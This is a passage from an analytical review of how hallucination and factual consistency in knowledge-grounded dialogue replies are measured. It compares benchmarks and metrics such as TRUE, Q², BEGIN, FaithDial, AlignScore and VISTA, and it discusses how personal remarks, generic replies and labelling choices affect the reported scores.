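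Not all entailment models share the ANLI model's weakness on dialogue. In *WeCheck*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a much smaller entailment model on a mixture of four datasets, including ANLI. It averaged 77.2 on the same summary sets and 83.8 on the dialogue sets, so unlike the ANLI model, it did better on dialogue. Training data may matter as much as the type of metric.

The comparison is less secure because all three dialogue sets derive from Wizard of Wikipedia, and so represent one style of conversation, and because one of them comes from the paper that introduced Q². However, Q² was also the best single metric on DialFact.

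The dialogue sources in *TRUE* are also very short, with none longer than 174 tokens. *TRUE* pooled its datasets, apart from VitaminC, and grouped the texts by source length. All three leading metrics did worse when the source was longer than 200 tokens, though the ANLI model and Q² still scored above 82.5 on sources of more than 500. Almost all the texts with these longer sources are summaries, so the decline could come from the length of the source, the difficulty of judging summaries, or both.

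This gap matters for dialogue outside Wizard of Wikipedia. CMU-DoG and TopicalChat have much longer sources, and a system that retrieves whole documents may use even longer ones. *TRUE* contains no dialogue with sources this long, so it can't show how well the metrics would handle it.

These scores also don't show that one cut-off would suit both tasks. *TRUE* calculated AUC within each dataset, so it never compared a summary's score with a reply's. Wu and colleagues found that the spread of scores varied greatly between metrics and even between CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries, which made a fixed cut-off hard to choose. Dialogue would make the choice harder, because acknowledgements and questions can lower a good reply's score.

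### The conversation that the tests left out

Critics can object that these projects made dialogue look more like summaries before testing it. Rashkin and colleagues wanted to avoid chit-chat, so they sampled Wizard of Wikipedia replies only where the previous turn contained a question mark. The labelled data from the Q² paper left out supported replies that were only chit-chat. *TRUE* removed the personal replies from DialFact.

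DialFact contains 22,245 replies based on Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, about half machine-made and half human-written. Gupta and colleagues produced the machine-made replies by editing human replies or by using a chatbot whose evidence was either missing or misleading. Crowd workers wrote the rest, making factual claims that the evidence would support, refute or leave undecided.

Annotators first decided whether a reply was verifiable, meaning it contained at least one factual claim they could check against Wikipedia. In one example, a speaker with family in Ireland asks whether the other person has been there. The reply "I haven't been but want to!" is not verifiable. A reply adding that Ireland is in the North Atlantic is verifiable and supported, while one that places it in the North Pacific is refuted.

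*TRUE* used a part of DialFact with 10,436 replies, of which annotators classed 1,745 (17%) as personal. All of these were machine-made, because the crowd workers were told to write factual replies, and they made up 38% of the machine-made replies. That figure isn't an estimate for ordinary conversation, because Gupta and colleagues deliberately selected machine-made replies that were difficult for existing classifiers. In their separate test portion, the share was 21%.

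A defender of the shared test could answer that removing personal replies is correct, because a reply that makes no factual claim has nothing for the source to support. A developer could filter out such replies and run the shared metric on the rest. *TRUE* suggests automatically excluding the parts of a text that aren't factual.

But building that filter is difficult. The best of the simple methods Gupta and colleagues tried had an F1 of only 39.1% for finding replies that weren't verifiable. People also had trouble with the distinction, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.49. One difficult case was the statement that Guns N' Roses was the greatest rock band of all time, which could be an opinion or a claim to check.

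Filtering whole replies also leaves personal statements inside factual replies. The supported reply about Ireland begins by saying that the speaker hasn't been there, which no encyclopedia could confirm. *TRUE* examined 180 texts that at least one of the three leading metrics had misclassified. In 10 of the 62 dialogue replies among them (16%), a metric had wrongly treated a personal statement as unsupported content. Because the sample contained only errors, the 16% doesn't show how often the problem occurs in all replies.

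In one of these cases, the source defines philately as the study of stamps. The reply is a single sentence that begins "I've never heard of stamps" and then gives the definition correctly. A filter that removes whole sentences would either keep the personal remark or lose the fact. In another case, a reply accurately reports that therapy and gradual exercise help some patients, then adds that the speaker will try them. SummaC and the ANLI model both marked this reply as unsupported.

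The formal definition of AIS has a similar gap. In one example, a system gives George Harrison's age and then asks whether the user has heard the album. The question has a clear meaning, but it isn't a statement, so it can't meet the third condition. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that future work might judge only the statements in such a reply, or check the assumptions behind the question. They describe evaluating systems that mix information with entertainment as an open problem.

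DialFact's results also suggest that conversational wording affects fact-checking. Using annotator-selected evidence, a model trained on FEVER and VitaminC correctly sorted 57.6% of replies into three categories. A model trained on FEVER claims rewritten in a conversational style got 63.5%, and further training on synthetic dialogue data raised this to 69.2%. The models also differed in design, so style may not explain the whole gain.

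These figures look much worse than SummaC's AUC of 84.1 on DialFact, even though SummaC's entailment model had also trained on VitaminC. AUC and accuracy are different measures, and the tasks also differed. *TRUE* merged the refuted and undecided replies and dropped the personal ones, while Gupta and colleagues kept three categories and placed personal replies among the undecided. Some of the apparent success on dialogue may come from the simpler task in *TRUE*.

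### The high score for word overlap on BEGIN

The scores on BEGIN give a different reason to doubt *TRUE*'s dialogue results. A simple F1 score for the words a reply shares with its source reached an AUC of 86.4 on BEGIN, higher than all three leading metrics. The same method scored 65.9 on the Q² replies, 72.3 on DialFact and an average of 59.7 on summaries.

BEGIN's supported replies stay unusually close to the source's wording. Their average overlap with the source is 0.553, compared with 0.207 for unsupported replies. The gap is much smaller in the Q² set, where the averages are 0.368 and 0.264. A metric can therefore do well on BEGIN by detecting copied words, even if it cannot recognise a supported paraphrase.

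BEGIN also narrows the gap between the leading metrics. Q² led the ANLI model by an average of less than five points across all three dialogue sets, but by more than eight without BEGIN. With only three datasets, one unusual set can change the average considerably.

*TRUE* used the first version of BEGIN, which contains sentences from the replies of two systems trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. The score of 86.4 does not apply to the later version.

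### Shared checkers and collections since TRUE

Later researchers trained checkers to work across tasks. For WeCheck, Wu and colleagues gathered system-written summaries, dialogue replies, and sentence pairs from PAWS. They used three existing metrics to estimate which texts were supported, then trained a model with 435 million parameters on the combined estimates. It averaged 83.0 on the summary sets in *TRUE* and 86.2 on the dialogue sets, outperforming the much larger ANLI model on both.

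WeCheck's training experiments support the idea that learning to judge summaries also helps with judging dialogue. When Wu and colleagues used only summaries at this stage, the checker scored 85.2 on dialogue. It scored 84.2 with only dialogue replies and 86.7 with only paraphrases. They suspect that the dialogue replies were poor training material because they came from weak systems. Another possible reason is that the metrics supplying the estimates worked poorly on conversational language. Either could explain why dialogue data helped in DialFact but not in WeCheck.

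AlignScore takes the shared approach further. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) explain in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* that its training data contains 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering, paraphrase and summarization, but not dialogue. It scores a text much as SummaC does, but compares each sentence with chunks of about 350 tokens from the source rather than with single source sentences.

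The larger chunks help with summaries that combine facts from neighbouring sentences, but they make little difference in *TRUE*'s dialogue sets, where the whole source fits into one chunk. Even with larger chunks, a follow-up question still counts as much as a factual claim.

Wang, Kulkarni and Qi also found that small changes in how names and numbers were written could cause errors in AlignScore. It gave 0.965 to a sentence that changed "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze", but 0.021 to one that wrote an elevation of "2,000 ft" as "2000 ft". To make their own checker, LIM-RA, they cleaned the training data, cut it to about a tenth of its size, and added examples with altered names and numbers.

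Both checkers perform almost equally on the two tasks. The unweighted means of the paper's scores are 82.2 on summaries and 81.8 on dialogue for AlignScore, and 83.8 and 82.4 for LIM-RA. This is stronger evidence for a shared metric than the original *TRUE* results, where the ANLI model and Q² each scored higher on one task than the other. However, the three dialogue datasets are the same as in *TRUE*, with short sources and without DialFact's personal replies.

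*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tests checkers on different data. It combines seven datasets, most of them about answers from search engines and question-answering systems, and converts their labels to yes or no. Four datasets supply the 13,322 training examples. The other three, including BEGIN, are only for testing, so the benchmark measures how a checker handles dialogue replies without training on BEGIN. It uses the later version of BEGIN, which has sources from all three of the older conversation datasets.

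T5-XXL-TRUE, an entailment model from the *TRUE* team, transferred well to BEGIN. Its macro-average F1 there was 86.4% before any training on AttributionBench and 91.5% afterwards, its best result on any of the seven datasets. On ExpertQA, which consists of specialist questions, the trained model scored only 57.1%. The subject matter and the evidence seem to have caused more difficulty in these tests than the conversational form.

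GPT-4 scored 77.5% on BEGIN with a simple prompt. It accepted about 39% of the unsupported replies in the test, and these made up almost all its errors. Personal statements caused the opposite error in *TRUE*, the rejection of supported replies, so judge models may need a different remedy from entailment models. GPT-4 is far older than the judge models available in 2026, which may do considerably better.

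High scores on BEGIN call for some caution, because its first version rewarded simple word overlap and AttributionBench did not test a word-overlap method. BEGIN also supplies only 436 of AttributionBench's 3,296 test examples. AttributionBench reports the BEGIN results separately, so readers can see how a checker performs on dialogue.

Pooling datasets can also introduce errors unrelated to the type of text. Li and colleagues examined more than 300 of GPT-3.5's mistakes across AttributionBench. About two thirds involved overlooked details or missing inferences. Another 26.8% arose because the human annotators had seen a whole web page while the model received only an extract, so the yes-or-no labels did not always apply to the text the model was given.

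Other broad collections, such as SHAM-Bench, contain no dialogue, so even a high score on them would leave a checker's performance on replies unknown.

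## The view that dialogue needs its own labels and test sets

A good reply often mixes facts with opinions, questions and courtesies, and Honovich and colleagues consider this mix unique to dialogue. Researchers who agree argue that a test designed for summaries will penalize the non-factual parts as if they were invented facts. They want labels that separate non-factual content from invented facts, and collections of real replies for testing metrics.

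They also see a problem with scoring a reply by its similarity to a human-written one. A remark about coffee has many good replies, and a system's reply may be good but share few words with the human-written one. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adds that dialogue is relatively tolerant of appropriate "hallucination" that draws on the dialogue history.

### Replies with nothing to check

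*Rome was built in 1776* (Santhanam, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2021) uses a separate label, "non-verifiable", for replies that need no checking. In its example, one person asks another to name a favorite tennis player, and the source lists the sport's "Big Four" as Federer, Nadal, Djokovic and Murray. A reply that calls Federer the best is non-verifiable because it is an opinion, even though his name appears in the source. "Rafael Nadal is my favorite of the Big Four" is also an opinion, but it implies that Nadal belongs to the group, which the source confirms. A reply that says the speaker likes Djokovic and adds that he has played among the world's top ten is hallucinated, because the source contains no rankings.

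Crowd workers applied the labels in two stages. They first saw the conversation and the reply without the source, and rated how appropriate the reply was and how much it needed checking. Only replies that scored at least 3 out of 5 on both ratings went on to the second stage, where workers compared them with the source.

The study covered 3,600 replies from GPT-2 models of four sizes, all trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. Of the 2,781 that workers found appropriate, 912 (33%) contained nothing to check. These included opinions, suggestions, changes of topic, yes-or-no questions and personal information.

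*TEA-Bench* (2026) applies the same idea to systems that offer emotional support and can look up maps, weather and news. For each conversation, it counts all the system's replies (T), those with factual content (F), and those with hallucinated factual content (H). The share of replies with factual content is F/T. If a system gives ten replies, four with factual content and one of those hallucinated, the hallucination rate is 10% of all replies but 25% of those with factual content. A rate based on all replies would therefore fall if the system gave more replies without factual content.

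### How Q² scores a reply

Honovich and colleagues designed Q² to check the factual parts of a reply and ignore the rest. It adapts the question-based metrics for summaries, QAGS and FEQA, in six steps:

1. A parser marks the names and noun phrases in the reply.
2. For each marked phrase, a language model writes up to five questions that the phrase answers.
3. A question-answering model answers each question from the reply itself. Q² discards the question if the answer differs from the marked phrase. It also discards questions that have "I" or "you" as the subject or contain "my" or "your".
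4. For each phrase, the model takes the best remaining question and answers it from the source, or reports that the source has no answer.
5. Q² compares the two answers. Identical answers score 1, and a missing answer scores 0. In other cases, an entailment model compares them, with the question attached to each for context. Entailment scores 1 and contradiction scores 0. If neither holds, the score is the F1 for shared words.
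6. The reply's score is the average over its questions.

The entailment model is meant to handle differences in wording. If the question is where the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed, the answer taken from the reply might be "LA" and the one from the source "Los Angeles". QAGS would score this pair 0 because the answers share no words, but an entailment model can match them as the same place.

In the paper's main example, a system writes "coffee is very acidic. it has stimulating effects on humans." According to the source, coffee is only slightly acidic, and its stimulating effect comes from caffeine. Seven of the reply's ten words also appear in the source, so a count of shared words would give it a high score. Q² marks "coffee" and generates the question "What is very acidic?" The source describes nothing as very acidic, so the model finds no answer and the question scores 0. If the only other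 question, about the stimulating effect, scored 1, the reply would score 0.5.

Q² catches this error only if the answering model takes the word "very" into account. A model that ignores it would answer "coffee" from the source, an exact match with the reply that scores 1. Other errors lead to answers that clearly differ. One system wrote that giant pandas "are reliant on vulnerable species", although its source called the panda a "conservation reliant vulnerable species". When asked what pandas are reliant on, the model answered "conservation" from the source, which didn't match the reply, so the question scored 0.

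### Personal remarks and replies without questions

The pronoun rule is the part of Q² most specific to dialogue. Under this rule, Q² discards the question "What do I love?", which it generates from the remark "I love cats". Honovich and colleagues consider such remarks acceptable whatever the source contains.

The rule checks only the question, so it misses some opinions. In one conversation, a system wrote, "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue." The source supports the second sentence. But one of the two questions that Q² generated was "What is purple?", which the reply answers with "my favorite color". The rule keeps this question because "my" appears only in the answer. If that question scored 0 and the other scored 1, this good reply would get 0.5, the same as the faulty reply about coffee.

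Some replies produce no usable questions. Q² then runs the entailment model on the whole reply, the method it was designed to improve on, and gives a score of 1 for entailment, 0 for contradiction and 0.5 for neither. This happened for about 20% of randomly chosen replies, which Honovich and colleagues attribute mainly to chit-chat. A greeting such as "Hi, how are you?" would probably score 0.5 and so fail, because their experiments count scores of 0.5 or below as unsupported.

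### The Q² test set

To test the metric, three of the paper's authors labelled replies from two systems trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. The systems were MemNet, which Dinan and colleagues had introduced with that dataset, and dodecaDialogue, a model trained on many dialogue tasks. The annotators read each system's replies until they had 150 unsupported ones, then until they had 150 supported ones. They chose unsupported replies that were clear and coherent, which made them harder to detect, and skipped supported replies that were only chit-chat.

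They then labelled both systems' replies to all 544 conversations they had selected, for a total of 1,088 replies. 34.2% of dodecaDialogue's replies and 50.4% of MemNet's were unsupported. Because the annotators searched for examples of each kind, these figures are not the systems' ordinary error rates.

The table shows how well Q² and two simpler methods classified the examples, half of which were unsupported.

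| Method | Unsupported replies caught | Supported replies accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q² | 86.7% | 67.9% | 77.3% |
| Q² with shared words instead of entailment | 91.0% | 55.2% | 73.1% |
| Entailment model on the whole reply | 83.7% | 46.8% | 65.3% |

Plain entailment rejected more than half of the supported replies. Most of Q²'s advantage came from accepting 21 percentage points more of them, though it also caught slightly more unsupported ones. This fits the argument that plain entailment is too strict for dialogue. However, Honovich and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.5 arbitrarily, and it treats every "neither" from the entailment model as a rejection. A better cut-off might reduce the gap.

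The rule about pronouns contributed little to this result. Honovich and colleagues compared versions of Q² with and without it, using one generated question per phrase in both. For dodecaDialogue, removing the rule lowered the average score of supported replies from 0.700 to 0.675 and that of unsupported replies from 0.265 to 0.243, so the gap between them barely changed. The gap also barely changed for MemNet. The rule might matter more in ordinary conversation, since the test set excluded supported replies that were only chit-chat.

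Q² also outperformed the methods it was compared with on two other dialogue datasets. On 260 replies from TopicalChat, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.47 with human ratings of how well each reply used the source, compared with 0.33 for the best of the other metrics. On Dialogue NLI, a set of sentence pairs from conversations between people with assigned personalities, Q² classified 74.5% of pairs correctly, while plain entailment classified 67.4% correctly.

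Honovich and colleagues switched off the rule about pronouns for Dialogue NLI, where a remark should agree with a description of the speaker or something the speaker said earlier, such as "I have a dog". The metric has to check personal remarks there. Whether it should ignore a personal remark therefore depends on the source text as well as the remark.

### BEGIN and the "generic" label

BEGIN addresses the problem by changing the labels that people give to replies. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) described the first version in *Evaluating Groundedness in Dialogue Systems*. It contained 8,113 replies from GPT-2 and T5 models trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. They kept two of the three categories used by entailment models, entailment and contradiction, but divided the third, "neither", into hallucinated, off-topic and generic replies.

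The table gives each label's share of the first version's development set, with an example from the paper and the corresponding label in the later version.

| First label | Share | Example | Later label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 33.6% | Bob Ross was an American painter and television host, as the source states | Fully attributable |
| Generic | 27.5% | "It seems you might like skiing in the winter", with a source that defines a ski | Generic |
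| Hallucination | 32.2% | Tucson is one of the most visited US cities, with a source about its television market | Not attributable |
| Off-topic | 6.1% | A remark about the invention of rayon, with a source about Toyota's hybrid cars | Not attributable |
| Contradiction | 0.6% | Law school takes ten years, with a source that gives three | Not attributable |

The separate "generic" label lets researchers see whether a system avoids errors by giving little information. With only two labels, vague replies would have to count as supported or unsupported. Counting them as supported would let a system get a perfect score by answering "Sounds good" every time, while counting them as unsupported would treat a harmless courtesy as being as bad as an invented statistic.

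Applying the five labels was difficult. Annotators rated each sentence on a series of questions, and a fixed procedure turned their ratings into a label. The procedure checked for "generic" and "off-topic" first and stopped as soon as one applied, so a reply labeled generic could also contain hallucinated information. This may have been true of 78% of the generic replies in the development set. Some categories also overlapped. In a conversation about bees, "They have pretty big personalities" could be generic or off-topic.

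The later version, published in 2022, has only three labels. It contains 12,288 replies from four systems of the GPT-2 and T5 era, trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. Three annotators judged each reply, whereas most replies in the first version had only one annotator. They labelled 23.5% of the replies fully attributable, 6.4% generic and 70.1% not attributable.

The generic share was much lower than the 27.5% in the first version's development set. The new systems and datasets may explain part of the drop. Another likely reason is that the original procedure labelled replies as generic even when they contained invented details.

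About seven in ten replies in the later version of BEGIN are unsupported, so a metric that rejected every reply would be right about 70% of the time. Dziri and colleagues intended BEGIN only for testing and provided no training data, to discourage developers from building metrics fitted to its quirks. Metrics' scores on BEGIN depend partly on how closely its supported replies copy the source.

The "generic" label does not cover all ordinary conversation. Dziri and colleagues accept that people may talk about their opinions, feelings and experiences, but in both versions they count such statements as unsupported when a system with a source makes them. Researchers who agree that dialogue needs its own labels still disagree about what those labels should be. "I love to take walks in the park" is a hallucination under BEGIN's rules and non-verifiable under those of Santhanam and colleagues, while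 Q² ignores it.

BEGIN's labels also don't account for whether a reply answers the other speaker. In one example, a user who loves eating at Starbucks asks whether the system has been there, and the system responds with a fact about the company's first location. Annotators for the first version rated how cooperative each reply was, but this rating did not affect the label. A system that repeats its source at every turn can therefore get a perfect score on BEGIN.

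### What the audit of human replies found

The three datasets used for BEGIN were meant to teach systems to base their replies on a source. Dziri and colleagues audited them in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* and found that over 60% of the human replies in each were wholly or partly unsupported. Two linguists judged 200 replies from each dataset, and the table gives the full results. Unlike BEGIN, the audit separates supported replies that respond to the other speaker from those that do not.

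| Human replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly unsupported | 19.7% | 61.4% | 46.8% |
| Partly unsupported | 42.3% | 5.1% | 17.1% |
| Supported and responsive | 24.1% | 16.2% | 22.9% |
| Supported but unresponsive | 8.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Generic | 5.3% | 13.2% | 12.7% |

Although the totals are similar, most unsupported replies in Wizard of Wikipedia combine supported and unsupported content, while most of those in CMU-DoG contain nothing from the source. In a second round, four trained crowd workers labelled 4,000 more replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and found 74.4% wholly or partly unsupported, so the linguists' figure was not just due to a small sample.

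The linguists also classified what each reply was doing. "Disclosure", meaning talk about the speaker's own thoughts, feelings or experiences, accounted for 50.9% of the unsupported content in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat. Much of the rest was facts the speakers had added, some true and some false. Dziri and colleagues call disclosure natural in conversation, but point out that speakers often ignored the source when they talked about themselves.

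Systems trained on these replies also gave unsupported replies, usually more often than the humans did. GPT-2 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia did so 81.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the humans. The rate was 68.5% for DoHA, a system with separate mechanisms for processing the source and the conversation. CTRL reduced the rate to 36.0%, but many of its supported replies did not respond to the other speaker.

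The human replies are therefore poor references for scoring systems. Suppose a user asks whether the system surfs, and the human reply on record is "I absolutely love to surf". A score based on shared words would be higher for a system that made the same claim than for one that gave a fact from the source. For this reason, the FaithDial team did not compare systems' replies with the human ones when it later tested systems on these three datasets.

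The choice of labels strongly affects the hallucination rates. In the audit, 81.2% of GPT-2's replies on Wizard of Wikipedia were unsupported. Santhanam and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on that dataset and gave it the source sentence the human wizard had chosen. They reported a hallucination rate of 19.0% for their smallest model, using a similar method of generating text.

Santhanam and colleagues had already removed the inappropriate and non-verifiable replies, while the audit counted personal opinions as hallucinations. But this can't explain the whole gap. If a third of the smallest model's appropriate replies were non-verifiable, as in the study overall, counting them all as hallucinated would raise its rate only to about 46%. The study's crowd workers could also accept information from the conversation as support, and may have overlooked errors that the audit's linguists caught.

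### FaithDial

FaithDial attempts to repair Wizard of Wikipedia rather than only measure its faults. Dziri and colleagues chose that dataset because its sources are short and few of its replies are wholly unsupported, so workers can often keep part of the original reply. The repaired dataset contains 5,649 conversations with 50,761 turns.

Ten trained crowd workers read each reply from the wizard, decided what was wrong with it and edited it. They replaced unsupported content with information from the source, added information to generic replies, and made unresponsive replies address the other speaker. They had to restate the source in their own words instead of copying passages from it.

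In the surfing conversation, one edit led to another. The original wizard claimed to love surfing and asked whether there were sharks nearby, so the user replied about sharks in the Gulf of Mexico and asked where the wizard liked to surf. That reply no longer made sense once the wizard had become a bot that cannot surf, so a worker changed it to a question about whether there are waves outside the ocean. The wizard's next reply originally described a hidden cove with great waves near their home, but the rewritten version explains that lakes and rivers can have standing waves, a fact given in the source.

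Workers edited 84.7% of the wizard's replies but only 28.1% of the user's turns. The FaithDial paper reports that 20.9% of the original replies were supported, based on the workers' labels, compared with 94.4% of the rewritten ones, based on a separate check of 500 replies.

FaithDial requires the wizard to admit ignorance when the source has no answer, and such admissions are common in the new conversations. A linguist examined 45 conversations and found that 48% contained something the wizard could not answer from the source. In those conversations, workers had changed an average of a third of the wizard's replies to admit this. Half of these changes followed factual questions about the topic, 30% followed personal questions, and 20% followed opinions. FaithDial therefore tests whether a system recognises when its source has no answer, as well as whether it avoids posing as a person.

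### Training and testing systems on FaithDial

Systems hallucinated less when Dziri and colleagues trained them on FaithDial instead of the original Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. Human annotators judged 200 replies from each system and found hallucinations in 55.8% of those from T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, compared with 23.2% after training on FaithDial. The improvement carried over to two other datasets. On TopicalChat, T5 trained on FaithDial hallucinated in 41.0% of its replies, compared with 71.4% for T5 trained on TopicalChat itself. On CMU-DoG, the corresponding figures were 48.4% and 68.4%.

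The best system trained on FaithDial also responded appropriately to 83.2% of questions that could not be answered from the source. The best system trained on Wizard of Wikipedia did so for 33.3%, but it was trained with a different method, so the difference may not be due entirely to the data.

FaithDial also supplied the training data for an automatic detector, called a critic. Its unsupported examples were original wizard replies, and its supported examples were a mixture of original and rewritten ones. The critic's results exaggerated the benefit of training on FaithDial:

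| T5 trained on | Hallucinated, according to the critic | Hallucinated, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 46.5% | 55.8% |
| FaithDial | 4.3% | 23.2% |

The critic ranked the two systems correctly but missed most of the hallucinations in the better one. This may be because it partly learned the style of the rewritten replies, and so accepted replies from any system that imitated that style. A developer who uses FaithDial to compare systems should therefore have people check a sample of the replies.

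### The objection that FaithDial treats natural conversation as error

FaithDial's standard seems unfair to the people who wrote the original replies. They were instructed to be engaging and could reply without using the source, so their conversations mix facts with personal feelings, as ordinary chat does. A critic might argue that it is wrong to label most of these replies as hallucinated when they are good conversation.

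Defenders of FaithDial can answer that the human wizard was only a stand-in, since Dinan and colleagues collected the conversations to replace the wizard with a machine. A person who claims to love surfing may be telling the truth, but the same claim can mislead when it comes from a chatbot, which has never surfed.

In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) asked 286 crowd workers whether a machine could truthfully make remarks taken from nine sources of dialogue. Some workers imagined a humanoid robot and others an advanced chatbot. The workers considered nearly everything in a set of restaurant and travel bookings possible for a machine. They rejected about half of the personal descriptions in PersonaChat, a popular source of training data, and about 14% of the wizards' replies in Wizard of Wikipedia.

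That 14% only partly supports FaithDial's bot. In the audit, 62.0% of the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia were unsupported, and about half of the unsupported content was personal disclosure. This suggests that roughly a third of all replies were unsupported mainly because of personal content, more than twice the share that workers thought a machine could not truthfully say. People may think a machine could truthfully make a remark such as "science fiction is an amazing genre", even though no source supports it.

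The comparison is rough because Gros and colleagues sampled only about 100 replies from each source, and many workers gave unclear reasons for their ratings. Attitudes may also have changed since 2022 because far more people now talk to AI systems.

Defenders can also point out that FaithDial's wizard still converses. Of its supported replies, 35.5% include follow-up questions, 18.3% acknowledge what the user said, and 36.2% express opinions that the source supports. The supported replies in the original dataset are almost entirely factual statements. Dziri and colleagues found that training on FaithDial also made T5's replies more engaging, raising their average rating from 1.72 to 2.33 on a scale of 1 to 4.

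This rating does not settle the objection, because annotators rated engagement only for supported replies, so a charming but unsupported remark about a love of surfing would have received no rating. The results also varied between datasets. On TopicalChat, T5 trained on FaithDial got lower ratings than T5 trained on TopicalChat for engagement (2.20 against 2.56) and for cooperation with the other speaker (3.07 against 3.53). On CMU-DoG, it got a higher rating for engagement but a slightly lower one for cooperation.

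FaithDial's rule suits a system that people consult for information, which is the use Dziri and colleagues had in mind. It would be a poor rule for a system meant to keep someone company or play a character. Even for an information service, a single hallucination rate combines claims that mislead users about the world, remarks that mislead them about the speaker, and opinions that may not mislead anyone.

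FaithDial's annotations contain some of the detail needed to separate these cases. Before editing an unsupported reply, workers recorded whether the problem was a personal experience, an opinion, a feeling, advice or an unsupported fact, so researchers could report each kind separately. Honovich and colleagues proposed a similar step for metrics, in which a program would sort the parts of a reply into facts, personal statements and chit-chat, and check each part against a suitable source.

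## The view that each claim should be judged by its kind

A single verdict on a reply can hide what went wrong with it. In one conversation that Lewis and colleagues gave their annotators, an accountant asks what the other speaker does. The reply describes the speaker as an engineer who knows a little about accounting, such as the fact that the modern field dates from 1494. The source supports the date but contains nothing about the speaker. Under an all-or-nothing rule, this reply fails just as it would if the date were invented, and one in which the speaker admitted not knowing the date could fail too.

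A developer who learns only that 30% of a system's replies are unsupported doesn't know what to repair. Researchers who hold this view split each reply into claims and label each claim by kind, much as Honovich and colleagues had proposed. Large language models have made this practical because they can do both steps.

### FActScore and the share of supported facts

The splitting step became popular through work on longer texts. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had language models write short biographies and divided each one into atomic facts, meaning short sentences that convey one piece of information. If A is the list of atomic facts in a text, the text's score is

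(number of facts in A that the source supports) / |A|,

where |A| is the length of the list. A system's FActScore is the average over its texts, with Wikipedia as the source.

Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so even judging the text sentence by sentence would lose information. They compare two biographies, one with 66.7% of its facts supported and the other with 10%. An all-or-nothing rule such as AIS gives both zero. In their human evaluation, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

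FActScore's assumptions suit biographies better than conversation. It gives every fact equal weight and assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a given fact. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because they contain few opinions, yet five of the 30 unsupported PerplexityAI facts they examined were subjective, including a prediction that an actor's achievements would prove heroic. They also removed every text in which the system declined to answer, which ChatGPT did 14.2% of the time. FActScore therefore has no separate category for opinions or abstentions, and a dialogue reply may contain both alongside its facts.

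### How VISTA sorts claims

VISTA, which Lewis and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, adds those categories. A judge model works through a conversation one system turn at a time:

1. It lists every claim in the turn, replacing words such as "he" or "it" with names. The list must include presuppositions, which are things the speaker takes for granted without asserting them.
2. It compares each claim with the source and with a store of claims accepted from earlier turns, and marks the claim as verified or unverifiable.
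3. It sorts each unverifiable claim into one of four categories: subjective, contradicted, lacking evidence or abstention. "Subjective" (the paper's term is "out-of-scope") covers opinions, recommendations, personal experiences and conversational remarks.
4. It adds the verified and subjective claims to the store. Keeping the subjective ones allows VISTA to notice if a system later contradicts its own stated opinion.

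The prompt for the first step uses the sentence "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique." This contains two claims: that embroidery is a needlework technique, and that the speaker didn't know it. The first claim is verified if the source defines embroidery, but the second can't be verified because no encyclopedia records what the speaker knew. "Subjective" fits the second claim best, although its wording resembles an abstention.

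Now suppose the speaker had been surprised to learn that embroidery is a kind of pottery. The remark about the speaker would still be subjective, but the presupposition would be contradicted. A metric that set the whole sentence aside as a personal remark would miss the error. An opinion can also imply something false. In another example from the same prompt, a speaker asked for Pixar films names *Finding Nemo* as a personal favorite, and the list of claims includes both the preference and the fact that Pixar made the film. If the speaker had named *Shrek*, a DreamWorks film, the preference would be just as legitimate, but the implied claim that Pixar made the film would be false.

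Three linguistics students labelled 227 turns from 140 conversations to see how common each kind of claim is. A model had already drafted the lists of claims, which the students could correct. The table gives their final labels, with examples from VISTA's prompts. The shares are computed from the counts because the paper's percentages don't match them.

| Label | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
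| Verified | 418 | 47.1% | Harvesting cork lets the tree keep growing, as the source implies |
| Subjective | 227 | 25.6% | The speaker's favorite painter is Monet |
| Lacking evidence | 213 | 24.0% | The Guardians are Ohio's only baseball team, with a source that mentions no others |
| Abstention | 22 | 2.5% | The speaker doesn't know how many dog breeds there are |
| Contradicted | 8 | 0.9% | A science park is indoors, with a source that describes it as outdoors |
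| Total | 888 | 100% | |

More than half of the 470 unverified claims were opinions, personal remarks or abstentions, so the result depends greatly on the rule used. If a single unverified claim fails a turn, 83% of the turns fail (189 of 227). Of the individual claims, 53% are unverified, but only 25% are factual claims that the source contradicts or fails to support. None of these figures can be used to estimate the rate in ordinary conversation, because Lewis and colleagues deliberately added extra contradictions and abstentions.

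### VISTA's accuracy

Lewis and colleagues compared VISTA with FActScore and with a judge model that gives the whole turn one verdict. They ran all three methods with eight language models on four benchmarks. One benchmark, FADE, consists of GPT-2 replies based on a database of facts. For two of the models, the table shows how often each method correctly decided whether a turn was supported.

| Benchmark and model | VISTA | FActScore | Single verdict |
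|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN, GPT-5 | 87.2% | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| FaithDial, GPT-5 | 79.5% | 67.0% | 64.7% |
| FADE, GPT-5 | 63.4% | 59.9% | 59.5% |
| AIS, GPT-5 | 60.2% | 59.2% | 57.4% |
| BEGIN, Llama-70B | 77.4% | 53.0% | 79.0% |
| FaithDial, Llama-70B | 72.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |

VISTA had the highest accuracy in 30 of the 32 combinations. In the other two, both with Llama-70B, the single verdict was slightly better, but chance could explain the difference. Chance could also explain GPT-5's small lead on AIS. All eight models are older than the best ones available in late 2026, which may gain less from a fixed procedure.

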